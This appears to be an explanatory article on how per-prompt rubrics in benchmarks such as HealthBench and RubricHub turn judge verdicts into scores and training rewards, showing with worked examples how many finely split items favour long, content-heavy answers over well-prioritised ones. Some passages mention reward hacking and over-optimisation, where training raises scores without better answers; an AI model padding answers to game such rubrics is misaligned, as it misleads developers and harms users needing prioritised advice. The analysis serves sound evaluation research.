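# How the number and fineness of rubric items tilt scores toward content that can be listed

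## How a rubric written for one prompt becomes a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers. Developers of large language models use rubrics to grade answers to open-ended requests, such as medical questions or writing tasks, that have no answer key. In the form now common in AI research, each prompt (the request put to the model) has its own rubric, and each criterion, or item, has a weight. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each item, and a program adds up the weights of the items met. Researchers use the total as a benchmark score or as a reward for training a model. The total therefore depends on how many items the rubric devotes to each thing an answer might do, and on how finely the rubric's writer has divided them. Facts, warnings and topics are easier to divide into items than good judgment about what to put first or leave out.

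### What a rubric contains

The best-known rubrics written for single prompts belong to HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, that OpenAI published in 2025. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and a judge marks it against that conversation's rubric. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 items in total. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark with a fixed 30 items per case, reports that the median HealthBench conversation has 11.

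In one HealthBench conversation an emergency physician wants to know what has changed in the guidelines for cardiac arrest in hospital: compression depth, drug intervals, airway management. The rubric has ten items. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) prints four of them, which amount to this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| The answer gives the compression depth as 2–2.4 inches (5–6 cm), unchanged in the 2023 update | +10 |
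| The answer notes that vasopressin no longer replaces epinephrine, though doctors may consider the two together | +8 |
| The answer recommends vasopressin alone in place of epinephrine | −6 |
| The answer leaves out waveform capnography, the standard check that a breathing tube is in place | −4 |

Each item is a statement about the answer that a judge can mark true or false without looking at the other items. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. HealthBench sorts its items under five headings: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. So a rubric can include items on how an answer is written as well as on its facts.

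Physicians are expensive, and training takes far more prompts than a benchmark, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the rubrics. The model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) received a question, a reference answer, and instructions to produce 7 to 20 self-contained items, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Rubrics for the roughly 20,000 prompts in each field averaged 7.5 items, close to the bottom of the permitted range. For a medical prompt about the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, the seven items include an Essential one for recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours and an Important one for explaining why doctors begin with a partial correction. Both points appear in the reference answer, and much of the rubric is that answer split into items a judge can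 check.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following, with much longer rubrics. Several models first draft items from the prompt and a reference answer. The drafts are then pooled, and items are merged only if they mean exactly the same thing, so a general check and a more specific version of it both stay. Finally, a model reads two strong answers and adds harder items meant to separate better answers from merely good ones. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 items on average.

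In one sample from the medical set, a patient recovering from ankle surgery asks why one foot turns red when it rests on the floor. The rubric has 30 items worth 228 points in total. It gives ten points each for explaining the redness in terms of gravity and circulation after surgery, listing warning signs that call for urgent care, and using the exact phrase "dependent rubor", the clinical name for this kind of redness.

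### From verdicts to a sum

The judge usually receives the conversation, the answer and a single item, and returns a yes or a no with a line of explanation. Other systems, such as the one in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), get all the verdicts from one call. Li and colleagues instruct their judge to count an item with several parts as met only if every part holds, and to treat examples that follow "such as" as optional. Judges make errors, some more than others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of items and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

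The rest is arithmetic. Let a rubric have *m* items, let $w_i$ be the weight of item *i*, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the item true of the answer and 0 if not. The summed score, which papers call explicit aggregation, is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator is the largest number of points an answer could earn, so an answer that meets every positive item and commits no listed fault scores 1. Dividing by it puts prompts with 7 and 30 items on the same scale but does not change the order of answers to the same prompt. Researchers have tried many refinements, but Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a sum or average of this sort remains the default.

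A worked case comes from Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A doctor describes a hemophilia patient with a joint bleed that will not stop and a falling blood pressure. Four items apply:

- +10 if the answer tells the doctor to call for help within the first one or two sentences
- −10 if it fails to direct the doctor to emergency help
- +7 if it mentions fluid resuscitation
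- +8 if it recommends factor replacement with a specific dose

The answer being graded covers fluids, mentions factor replacement without a dose, and never tells the doctor to call anyone. It gains 7 points and loses 10. The positive items total 25, so the score is −3/25, or −0.12.

Papers differ on how to handle a score below zero. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper clips every answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, so this one becomes 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training in medicine and other fields, clips its training reward in the same way. But *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a HealthBench protocol that lets a single conversation keep its negative score and clips only the average over all conversations. Under that rule, a harmful answer lowers the benchmark result more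 than a useless one does.

The other way to handle negative items is to give credit when the answer avoids the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues define their reward like this:

$$S' = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|\,(1-s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i|}$$

This score cannot fall below zero. The hemophilia answer now gets 7/35, or 0.20. An answer can also earn points just by avoiding errors. On the four cardiac arrest items in the table, an answer that ignores the question altogether omits capnography but makes no false claim about vasopressin, so it gets 6 of 28 points, or 0.21.

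The two treatments look further apart than they are. If *P* is the sum of the positive weights and *N* the sum of the negative ones without their sign, a little algebra gives

$$S' = \frac{P\,S + N}{P + N}$$

For any one prompt, *P* and *N* are constants. The second score is the first one scaled down and shifted up, so both rank the answers to that prompt in the same order. Only clipping changes the order, because it sets every score below zero to zero and a dangerous answer then ties with an empty one.

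Many training rubrics avoid the issue by having no negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues rephrased their Pitfall items in positive form, such as a statement that the response avoids misinformation. Li and colleagues trained one model with penalties and one without, and the one without scored higher on HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2). They attribute the difference to the judge, which is less accurate on negative items. That seems plausible, since the judge has to answer "yes" to an item like "fails to mention capnography" when the response is bad.

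### Letting the judge do the weighing

A judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues tested this too. They gave the judge the prompt, the answer and all the items with their category labels, had it rate the answer from 1 to 10, and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. Researchers call this implicit aggregation; a plainer name is a holistic score. A rubric-free judge, by contrast, rates or compares answers without a list of items.

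With a holistic score, the judge decides how much each item counts. It may or may not let a missed emergency outweigh nine small merits, and nobody can trace exactly why an answer got a 6 instead of a 7. A summed score is easy to audit because every point comes from an item, but somebody has to choose the weights in advance. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results with holistic scoring and found that fixed weights could be brittle, but they left the choice to practitioners because summed scores are easier to interpret.

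### From score to training reward

Either kind of score can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The usual algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt: sixteen in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, eight in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The judge scores each answer against the rubric. The algorithm then takes each score $R_i$, subtracts the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

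$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Both sets of experiments repeated this update for 300 steps, with a batch of prompts at each step.

Suppose four answers score 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70. The average is 0.50, so the algorithm reinforces the last answer and discourages the other three. If all four had scored 0.20 higher, the update would be the same. An item therefore affects the update only if some answers in the group meet it and others miss it. For the same reason, the two treatments of negative items produce identical updates when clipping has no effect. The update applies to the whole answer, so anything else the 0.70 answer contained, useful or not, also becomes more likely.

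### Why rubrics took over from preference scores

Before rubrics, developers who wanted to train on open-ended tasks mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on those predictions. The method works for almost any task, but it needs many comparisons, and the reward model outputs a single number without reasons. Reward models also learn to reward features that accompany good answers without making them good. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, gives response length and formatting as examples. Training on mathematics and programming can avoid these problems, because a program can compare a result with the known solution or run the code against tests. Most questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way.

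Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground. The formula supports this, since a task with a checkable answer is a rubric with one item. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give interpretability and control as two of the main motives for using rubrics. A developer can see which items an answer failed and change what counts by editing a sentence. Rubrics can also make up for a weak judge. When Gunjal and colleagues used a judge with 7 billion parameters, the trained policy reached 26.7% with holistic rubric scoring and 22.0% when the judge rated answers without a rubric. With a judge twice that size, the difference was only 0.1 points.

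Another hope was that rubrics would reduce length bias. A judge who forms a general impression of quality can mistake length for thoroughness. That mistake is less likely when the judge has to decide whether an answer gives the right compression depth, because padding doesn't help the answer meet that criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contrasts rubric rewards, which a reader can inspect item by item, with single-score reward models and judges prone to length bias. Fan and colleagues describe rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after quality has stopped improving.

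The reasoning is good for a single item. But a rubric may have thirty items, and a longer answer has room to meet more of them, so adding up the items can reward length.

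## How the number of items sets what the score rewards

An item's written weight is the number of points it carries, and its effective weight is its influence on which answer scores higher. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared the two in six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, the importance that developers declared for an indicator was very different from its actual influence. A rubric is also a composite index, made for one prompt. Its writer chooses the number of items as well as their weights, and adding items to a group can be enough to increase that group's influence.

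### Two answers about a blow to the head

Suppose a woman tells a language model that her brother fell and hit his head an hour ago and has vomited twice since, and she asks what to do. The urgent advice is to get emergency care, because he has vomited repeatedly after a head injury. The rubric for the answer has eight content items, which check for facts or advice, and two quality items, which check how well the answer sets its priorities. Each item is worth one point.

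| Item | Short answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says he should go to an emergency department now | 1 | 1 |
| Says he should not drive himself | 1 | 1 |
| Says someone should stay with him | 1 | 1 |
| Lists other danger signs, such as confusion or a seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Explains what a concussion is | 0 | 1 |
| Says which painkillers to avoid | 0 | 1 |
| Warns against alcohol | 0 | 1 |
| Says when he can return to work and sport | 0 | 1 |
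| Puts the urgent advice first (quality) | 1 | 0 |
| Separates what to do now from what can wait (quality) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** |

The short answer recommends taking the brother to hospital in its first sentence, then adds three related points and says the rest can wait. The exhaustive answer explains concussion and covers painkillers, alcohol and sport before it mentions the hospital. It scores higher, 8 to 6, though the short answer would help the family more.

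Suppose a more thorough rubric writer had split each content item in two. For example, the item on danger signs becomes one for confusion and one for seizures, and the item on work and sport becomes one for each. If each answer meets both halves of an item or neither, the short answer gets 10 of 18 points (0.56) and the exhaustive one gets 16 of 18 (0.89). The gap grows from 0.20 to 0.33, although the answers are unchanged.

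If the writer splits each content item into *k* parts, the gap is

$$\frac{8k-(4k+2)}{8k+2}=\frac{4k-2}{8k+2}$$

With five parts the gap is 0.43, and it approaches 0.5 as *k* grows. The short answer contains half of the listed content, so a rubric with no quality items would produce a gap of 0.5. A coarser rubric narrows the gap. If the writer joins the content items in pairs, going down the table, the answers tie at 4 of 6.

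### The break-even weight

Giving the quality items more points can make up for their small number, but how many points they need depends on how finely the other items are split. If each quality item is worth *q* points, the short answer scores 4 + 2*q* in the original rubric and the exhaustive answer still scores 8, so the short answer wins only if *q* is greater than 2. After the split, the short answer scores 8 + 2*q* and the exhaustive answer scores 16, so *q* must be greater than 4.

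The general condition is simple. Answer A beats answer B when the items that only A meets carry more weight than the items that only B meets:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, A \text{ only}} w_i \;>\; \sum_{i \,\in\, B \text{ only}} w_i$$

Items that both answers meet, or both miss, drop out. (A negative item works the same way if one counts avoiding the fault as meeting it.) Suppose B meets $\Delta C$ more content requirements than A, A meets $\Delta Q$ more quality items than B, and the writer has split every content requirement into *k* one-point items. Then A wins only if

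$$q > \frac{k\,\Delta C}{\Delta Q}$$

This formula does not include the total number of rubric items. Adding a hundred items that both answers meet would bring their scores closer together without changing their order.

In practice *q* has an upper limit, because rubric writers usually use a fixed scale. The average item in RubricHub's ankle-surgery rubric is worth 7.6 points, so a ten-point item outweighs one average item but not two.

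A summed score favours whatever the rubric's writer has divided most finely, so it leans towards content only when content has most of the items. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which style outscores content. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because the stylistic items outnumber the one about the fact. In the paper's second example, on longer hours, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks loses to a less informative one whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

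### Influence depends on variation

Within a group of answers, such as those a training algorithm compares, an item that every answer meets doesn't affect the ranking, however vital the advice, and neither does a quality item that every answer fails. A set of items can therefore have little influence because it has few items or because scores on those items hardly vary between answers.

Specialists in educational testing, who have long combined subtests into total scores, measure this influence with covariances. Let $X_i = w_i s_i$ be the points an answer gets from item *i*, and let *T* be the answer's total. Across a set of answers, the item's share of the variation in the total is

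$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_i, T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X_i,T)=\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$$

The items' shares add up to 1, and a group's share is the sum of its items' shares. If a fraction *p* of the answers meet an item, its variance is $w_i^2\,p(1-p)$, which is zero when every answer passes or every answer fails, and largest when half pass.

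The second term in the covariance explains why similar items gain influence together. An answer that mentions painkillers is also likely to mention alcohol and sport, since all three come from a habit of covering everything. Suppose that half the answers meet each of the ten items, so that every item has a variance of 0.25, and that any two content items have a correlation of 0.3, which makes their covariance 0.075. The eight content items form 28 pairs, and each pair counts twice in the variance of their sum:

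$$8(0.25) + 56(0.075) = 6.2$$

The two quality items form only one pair. With the same correlation of 0.3, their sum has a variance of 0.65. If quality is unrelated to content, the quality items account for 0.65/6.85, or 9.5%, of the variance in the total score, although they carry 20% of the points. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so the same correlation adds more variance to a long list than to a short one. The table gives the result under other assumptions.

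| Constructed case | Quality items' share of the points | Their covariance share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items vary independently | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within each group | 20% | 9.5% |
| The same, with a correlation of −0.2 between content and quality items | 20% | −2.9% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within each group, and each content item split into two that always go together | 11% | 2.6% |

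The share in the third case is negative because answers that cover more tend to be less well organised there, so answers that meet the quality items have lower totals on average. The quality items still add points, but mostly to answers that would score low anyway.

The covariance share is partly a convention, because it splits the variance that two correlated items share equally between them. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated. Paruolo and colleagues, who use Pearson's correlation ratio instead, found that correlation also causes a practical problem. In the indices they studied, it often meant that no set of non-negative weights could give the indicators their stated importance.

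Errors by the judge also change an item's influence. Fan and colleagues define an item's reward gain, $\Delta_i$, as the difference between the average score the judge gives to answers that really satisfy the item and to answers that don't. They show that the item's coefficient in the expected reward is $w_i\Delta_i$ instead of its weight, $w_i$. With a judge that never erred, every yes-or-no item would have a gain of 1. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gain averaged 0.71 and differed a good deal between items, with a variance of 0.14. An eight-point item with a gain of 0.5 has the same influence as a four-point item under a perfect judge. If a judge recognises the name of a drug more reliably than a sensible order of priorities, quality items lose influence in this way too.

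### People overweight what they see in detail

So far, each part of a split item has kept the full weight of the original. A careful writer who splits an eight-point item in two would give each half four points, leaving the balance unchanged. But experiments in decision analysis suggest that people do not adjust the weights enough.

Decision analysts help people choose between options, such as energy plans, by scoring each option on several attributes and weighting the attributes. They often group the attributes under broader objectives in a diagram called a value tree. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in trees that spelled out three objectives in three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of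 a tree than to the less detailed parts. The result held for several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker for those that derived the weights from holistic judgments. Weber and colleagues attributed the effect to salience, because spelled-out attributes come to mind more easily.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, illustrates the size of the effect with a later experiment that had two objectives, one divided into four attributes and the other into two. When people weighted the six attributes, the first objective's four received 0.64 of the total on average. When they weighted the two objectives directly, the first got about half. Equal weights for all six attributes would have given it 0.67, so the average was very close to the first objective's share of the attributes.

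That closeness fits the explanation by Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little towards what they think. Weights they collected from employees of an electric utility supported this model. But averages can exaggerate this pattern. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over a large group tend towards even weights and do not describe any individual. One person in Pöyhönen's example was almost perfectly consistent, giving the four-attribute objective 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 through its parts. Pöyhönen also found that splitting an attribute could lower its weight for some people.

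The bias has nevertheless been hard to remove. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five studies of splitting and reports that all found different weights for split and unsplit objectives. The bias also appeared when researchers had told participants to avoid it. One example is *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), a study of local residents and students that used a real case of lake and river regulation. There is less evidence from practice. Of the 61 environmental and energy cases that Marttunen and colleagues analysed, only one clearly had people weight all the attributes at once, as most of the experiments did.

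Rubric writers who set points item by item are in much the same position as those participants. But the experiments tested people, and language models write many of the rubrics used for training. Models may lack this bias or have a stronger one. If all items have equal weight, the bias makes no difference, because the total points are then exactly proportional to the number of items.

### When a long list is a fair measure

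A defender of summed scores could reply that the head-injury rubric has eight content items because there are eight things worth knowing, and for some prompts that reasoning is right. The emergency physician asked about three topics in the cardiac arrest guidelines. A response that covers all three answers more of the question than one that covers two, so the number of items met is a reasonable measure of how useful it is. Counting items works when each item is useful by itself, the items matter about equally, and the rubric writer has divided every part of the task equally finely.

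Decision analysts state the first condition formally. Adding up weighted attributes is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent, which roughly means that a preference about some of them does not depend on the levels of the others. Pöyhönen remarks that this condition often fails and that most analysts never check it. It fails in the head-injury example, where separate points for content and order cannot reflect how much the value of the content depends on its order. The advice to go to hospital is worth much less if the woman finds it after several paragraphs on painkillers and sport, and the date of her brother's next football match is worth almost nothing to her while he is vomiting.

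The number of items also depends on the writer's instructions. A writer who has to fill 30 items, as in ClinConsensus, will look for more things to list, even if the question is no more complicated.

Evidence on how well a plain count works is mixed. Fan and colleagues can't settle this, because they define the correct ranking as the one that puts answers satisfying more items first. Yang and colleagues used an outside standard, six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. With equal weights, the summed score picked the better answer in 58% to 81% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Weighting the same items and verdicts by importance added 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, after the researchers tuned two settings of their method for each benchmark. So for most of these pairs, it made little difference whether the items counted equally. This is some support for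 counting the items on the list, but new weights cannot give credit for a merit that no item describes.

How a writer divides the requirements into items also doesn't change the ranking when one answer meets everything the other meets and more. The division can decide the winner only when each answer has a merit the other lacks, as when one is fuller and the other better judged. A reader can check such a result by dividing the same requirements differently. In the head-injury rubric, the first four content items concern the emergency and the last four are background. If the writer had combined each set of four into one item, the short answer would have won by 3 points to 2.

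## Why rubrics list content more readily than judgment

A summed score leans towards content only when content has most of the items. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it usually will, because a writer can enumerate what an answer should contain but not everything that could be wrong with it. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A writer can list what a good answer should contain.
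2. A writer can't list all the ways an answer might be bloated, misleading or badly prioritised.
3. Rubric writers, whether people or language models, write the items they can list.
4. Therefore most of a rubric's weight falls on content.

Counting rubric items can test whether rubrics list content more often than judgment, but not whether the imbalance comes from the nature of the task or from habits that better instructions would change. The answer to that question depends on the argument's premises.

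### What a writer can foresee

People usually write a rubric before seeing the answers it will be used to grade. Someone who knows the cardiac arrest guidelines can list the compression depth, the drug intervals and the airway advice, and stop there. A reference answer makes listing such items even easier.

A rubric's list of items may have gaps. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five language models look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 physician-written items, about two per conversation. The models judged by majority vote that 89.1% of the conversations lacked an item for at least one checkable requirement that the prompt implied. This figure is rough, because the models often disagreed about where the faults were. But a missing item like this is easy to add once somebody notices it.

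Rubric writers can list useful content more easily than they can anticipate harmful additions. An answer to the woman whose brother hit his head could include a wrong painkiller dose, a digression on the history of bicycle helmets, or an assurance that he has no bleeding in the brain. Each would make the answer worse, but few writers would think of all three. Priorities are also hard to list, because eight pieces of advice can appear in 40,320 orders.

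One general item can cover any number of faults. "Contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every false claim, whether or not the rubric's writer foresaw it, and "puts the urgent advice first" rules out most of those 40,320 orders. The second premise is too strong if taken literally, because a writer can name kinds of fault without listing the instances. But a general item still counts as only one item. An answer that leaves out ten listed facts fails ten items, while an answer with ten false statements fails only the correctness item, just as it would for a single false statement.

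General items are also hard to judge. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a rubric can fail. It counts a requirement that all facts be true as a fault unless the rubric also specifies what to check, which sources to use, and how to settle conflicts. A judge who has only the answer and the item must find the errors from those alone.

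A writer can instead predict particular faults and penalise them. *KWBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models notice problems in professional work without prompting. It turns predictions of likely failures, written before any model was tested, into rubric items. Of its 1,131 mandatory items, 28% check that the answer avoids a specific trap. Dixit and Hosseini report that 39% of the 5,262 expert-written items in MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, are penalties. *ARES* (2026), a system that generates questions and rubrics from source documents, requires every rubric to have both positive and negative items.

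These examples show that including few penalties in a rubric is partly a choice. They don't fully answer the argument, because a penalty covers only a fault that somebody foresaw. That may be good enough for a benchmark if the predictable faults are also the dangerous ones. It is less reassuring in training, where a model can develop habits that nobody had seen when the rubric was written.

### How writers choose their items

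Some instructions for rubric writers filter out judgment. *Rubricon* (2026) is a system in which language models write rubrics and then refine them. In one step, a model receives a list of issues flagged in an answer and decides which should become new items. It is told to keep any issue that identifies a specific fact, value, threshold, caveat or follow-up step, and to skip issues that are vague, purely stylistic or "not objectively gradable". The model would therefore keep a complaint that the answer omits a threshold, but might skip a complaint that the answer buries its main point.

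Such filters are reasonable because graders disagree about vague items. Aich and colleagues give the example of a rubric that awards ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", which leaves the score to the grader's taste. They accept such terms if the rubric ties them to something concrete. Their example of a sound rubric, for a professional email declining a meeting, gives points for declining and proposing another time, for a greeting and sign-off, and for avoiding negative or insulting language. Two graders would probably agree on all of these. But this rubric reduces professionalism largely to a list of contents, so an email that put four paragraphs of apology before the refusal could still get full marks.

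Training results give developers another reason to prefer specific items. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model using the same general items for every prompt, such as that the response is concise and contains correct information. It did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each prompt, which they attribute to general items missing what a particular prompt requires. One of their two tests was HealthBench, which also grades with prompt-specific items, so part of the advantage may come from training on rubrics that resemble the test's.

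Physicians do write items that call for judgment. In Dixit and Hosseini's audit, the majority of the five models labelled 16.4% of the HealthBench Professional items as subjective, meaning they use evaluative terms without enough explanation. Dixit and Hosseini count these items as defects. Some surely are, but removing them all would also remove some of the items that assess quality.

So the third premise holds as a tendency, and a good part of the tendency comes from a reasonable wish for consistent grading.

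### Where the weight falls

A direct count supports this conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues took the 12,956 rubric items for 500 medical prompts from RubricHub and had a language model sort them by what the judge has to check. They call an item presence-based if it rewards an answer for containing something. An absence-based item either requires the judge to verify that the answer is true or penalises something undesirable. They sorted HealthBench's physician-written items the same way.

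| Category | Example | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Entity enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific assertion | States that in pregnancy plasma volume increases more than red cell mass | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
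| Style and communication | Uses clear language that a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements or contradictions | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits no category.

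The 90.2% figure is not the share of content items. The style items are presence-based, but an item on whether a layperson can understand the answer concerns the answer's quality. An absence-based item can also be about a single fact, such as the HealthBench item that penalises an answer for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The scheme has no category for priorities or relevance, so any items about them must be spread across the other categories.

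The table gives a rough upper limit on the weight of quality items. The three factual categories and the safety disclaimers are content by any reasonable definition, and together they carry 79% of the weight in RubricHub and 67.5% in HealthBench. If every other item were about quality, quality would have about a fifth of the weight in RubricHub and a third in HealthBench. The true shares are presumably smaller, since many of the correctness and constraint items are about facts.

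The sorting is imperfect. One HealthBench item, about the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions, appears under entity enumeration although it reads like a specific assertion. Such mistakes shift weight within the presence-based group but don't change the main split. Wording is a bigger problem, because a writer can often phrase the same requirement to fall on either side of that split, as "uses plain language" or "avoids jargon".

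The physicians' rubrics are less lopsided than the machine-written ones, but the difference may not be due to who wrote them. HealthBench includes negative points, while all the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics are positive, and the prompts also differ. The HealthBench figures do suggest that people produce the imbalance too, since physicians who were free to write penalties still put three quarters of the weight on things an answer should contain.

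This imbalance may be right for many medical questions, since the person asking mostly wants facts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the imbalance as one explanation for how training on these rubrics changed their model's answers, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

### Whether the points follow importance

A rubric full of content items could still work well if its writer gave most of the points to the items that matter most. Aich and colleagues examined this in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks.

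To decide what matters, they used a simulated panel. For each task a language model invented five experts, such as a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records. Playing each expert in turn, a model then labelled every item essential or not. If $n_i$ of the $N$ panellists call item *i* essential, its content validity ratio, a measure that Lawshe introduced in 1975 for questionnaires and tests, is

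$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

With five panellists, an item that four of them call essential gets a ratio of 0.6, and one that nobody calls essential gets −1. Aich and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these ratios and the sizes of the items' weights. They could do this for only 48 of the 60 rubrics, because the panel had rated every item the same in the other 12. The average correlation was +0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics it was negative, meaning that items with larger weights tended to be ones the panel thought less essential.

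The low average is more informative than the ten negative cases. The rubrics had about 15 items each, and a rank correlation over so few items is noisy. If the items were a random sample and the underlying correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about eleven of the 48 would be negative by chance. The panel also consisted of language models, so where it disagreed with the human experts, the experts may have been right. And the audit concerns whether items are essential, not whether they measure content or quality. Still, an average of 0.195 gives little reason to expect that written weights will correct for a lopsided list.

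Aich and colleagues also measured how cheaply an answer can fail something essential. They call an item core if most of the panel voted for it. Failure score retention is the share of the full score that an answer keeps if it fails one core item and meets everything else. They take the worst case, which is the core item with the fewest points. With positive weights only, the formula is

$$\text{FSR} = 1 - \min_{i\,\in\,\text{core}} \frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

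One of their examples is a memo on whether to freeze a software project for external review. A badly weighted rubric gives five points each for the right filename, a certain error figure and clear headings, but only one for the correct recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better rubric gives five points for the recommendation, three for the error figure and one for the filename, so the same memo scores 4 of 9, or 44%.

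The average retention in the 60 expert rubrics was 0.950, but retention can be that high with little bad weighting. In a rubric of *m* equally weighted items, an answer that fails only one keeps 1 − 1/*m* of the score, which is 0.90 with ten items, 0.95 with twenty, and 0.975 with forty. Each new item adds to the total, so the points for an existing essential item become a smaller share of it unless the writer takes the new item's points from inessential ones. In RubricHub's ankle-surgery rubric, the signs that call for urgent care are worth 10 of the 228 points, so an answer that leaves them out and meets every other item keeps 96% of the full score.

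An answer that omits the warning signs still ranks below an otherwise identical one that includes them. The danger is that an answer can make up for a missed essential by meeting other, easier items, and a longer list gives it more opportunities to do so.

### Experienced doctors and checklists

Medical schools ran into a version of this problem decades ago. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through timed stations where they examine, interview or treat a patient, often played by an actor. The examiner may tick off a checklist of actions, give global ratings of the whole performance, or do both. The checklist corresponds to a summed score and the global rating to a holistic one.

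*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) made checklists controversial. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents in family practice and 14 practising family physicians each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with simulated patients. The practising physicians scored lower than the trainees on the checklists, but not on the global ratings.

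The usual explanation is that a checklist penalises directness. A trainee works through the standard questions and gets a tick for each, while an experienced doctor asks only those whose answers would change the diagnosis. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), a second paper from the same group, classified every utterance in videotapes of the interviews. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said. Much of the rest was empathy, information and summaries of what the patient had told them, which earn no credit on a checklist that counts questions.

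That second study also tried to make expertise countable, and it mostly failed. Over the course of an interview, only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers considered the other patterns too subtle to count or classify. This fits the claim that judgment is hard to list, although with 14 people in each group the study could easily have missed real differences.

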